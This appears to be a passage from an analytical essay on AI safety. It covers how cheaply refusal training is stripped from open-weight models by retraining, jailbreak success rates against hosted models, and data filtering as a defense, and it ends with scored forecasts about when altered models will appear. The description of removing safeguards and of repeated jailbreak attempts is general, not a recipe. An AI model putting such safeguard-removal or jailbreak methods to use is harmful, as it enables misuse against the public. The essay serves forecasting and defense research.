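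With open weights, only one person has to pay to remove the safeguards, and everyone else can download the result. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 to remove the refusals of a large Llama 2 model. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, which would put the cost at about 1.3 cents per download. A defense that made the attack a hundred times as expensive would raise that to $1.29. Higher costs could still help by reducing how many people can do the work, as they did for Denuvo. Most producers of altered models have published only one, and few of them would spend $20,000 on it. But the defense fails if even one person does, and a criminal group or a government could easily afford it.

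The most hopeful reply is that AI safety is a young field and may improve as cryptography did. Gleave, who doubted for a decade that anyone could make models robust, now thinks defenders have the advantage in one important case, when an attacker wants detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation. The attacker has to keep the model cooperative for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Models themselves have also become more robust. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The training behind this improvement would still shape published weights, but the tests covered only attacks by prompt, not by retraining.

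The share of designs broken within a year was almost the same for the AES candidates and for the post-quantum submissions two decades later, so new cryptographic designs had hardly become safer. But over those decades users gained a small stock of old designs that had survived and that they could keep using.

Developers of open-weight models could build up a similar stock of methods that have held up for several years. Filtering is the obvious candidate, and according to Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI already used it for gpt-oss. Gleave says developers hesitate because it interferes with the most expensive stage of training. But testing it is affordable. FAR.AI can train a near-copy of one of Nvidia's small models for about $100,000 and estimates that a model with 120 billion weights would cost around $2 million.

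### Forecasts that could be scored

Several of the people who attack or defend these systems have published expectations, but without deadlines or probabilities, so nobody can score them. AISI expected more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defenses improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more precise, but it describes tests already done, in which skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7 per cent chance of success, and an attacker with 50 attempts would get past the safeguards at least once 97 per cent of the time.

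A forecast also needs an agreed definition of a successful jailbreak, but Anthropic points out that no common standard exists for grading them. It has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which SecurityBrief UK says combines four measures, including how much ability the attacker gains and how broadly. FAR.AI uses a simpler test for a universal jailbreak, which must draw detailed, relevant answers to at least 75 per cent of the questions on one kind of harm.

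The forecasts below use definitions that an outside judge could apply.

**Refusal training.** A fair forecast is about a 75 per cent chance that at least four of the first five qualifying models released in 2027 will have a public altered version within 30 days of release. A model qualifies if it is open-weight, has more than 100 billion weights, and its developer says it was trained to refuse harmful requests. An altered version counts if it answers at least 80 per cent of HarmBench requests and loses no more than a tenth of the original's score on a test of general ability. The judge has to test any version that nobody else has tested, because otherwise a model could count as unbroken only because nobody had checked. If each model has an 85 per cent chance of having such a version, the chance of at least four is 84 per cent. The 80 per cent threshold will exclude some careless alterations,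 and if that lowers each model's chance to 75 per cent, the chance of at least four falls to 63 per cent.

**Filtered data.** The forecast is a 30 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, someone outside the original team will publish a successful retraining of a *Deep Ignorance* model with less than half of the 300 million tokens that its designers say it withstood. Success means recovering at least half of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models on the designers' own biology tests. The forecast assumes a 60 per cent chance that someone tries seriously and publishes the result, and a 50 per cent chance of success if they do.

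**Hosted models.** There seems to be about a 30 per cent chance that AISI will report by the end of 2027 that its testers spent at least 100 hours on one hosted model without finding a universal jailbreak, as FAR.AI defines the term. One hundred hours is about fourteen times the longest time in AISI's December 2025 comparison. The results for Fable 5 and Astra make such a report believable, but AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round and doesn't always publish its hours. The report would show that hosted safeguards had improved far beyond the 2025 results, but it wouldn't change the other two forecasts.
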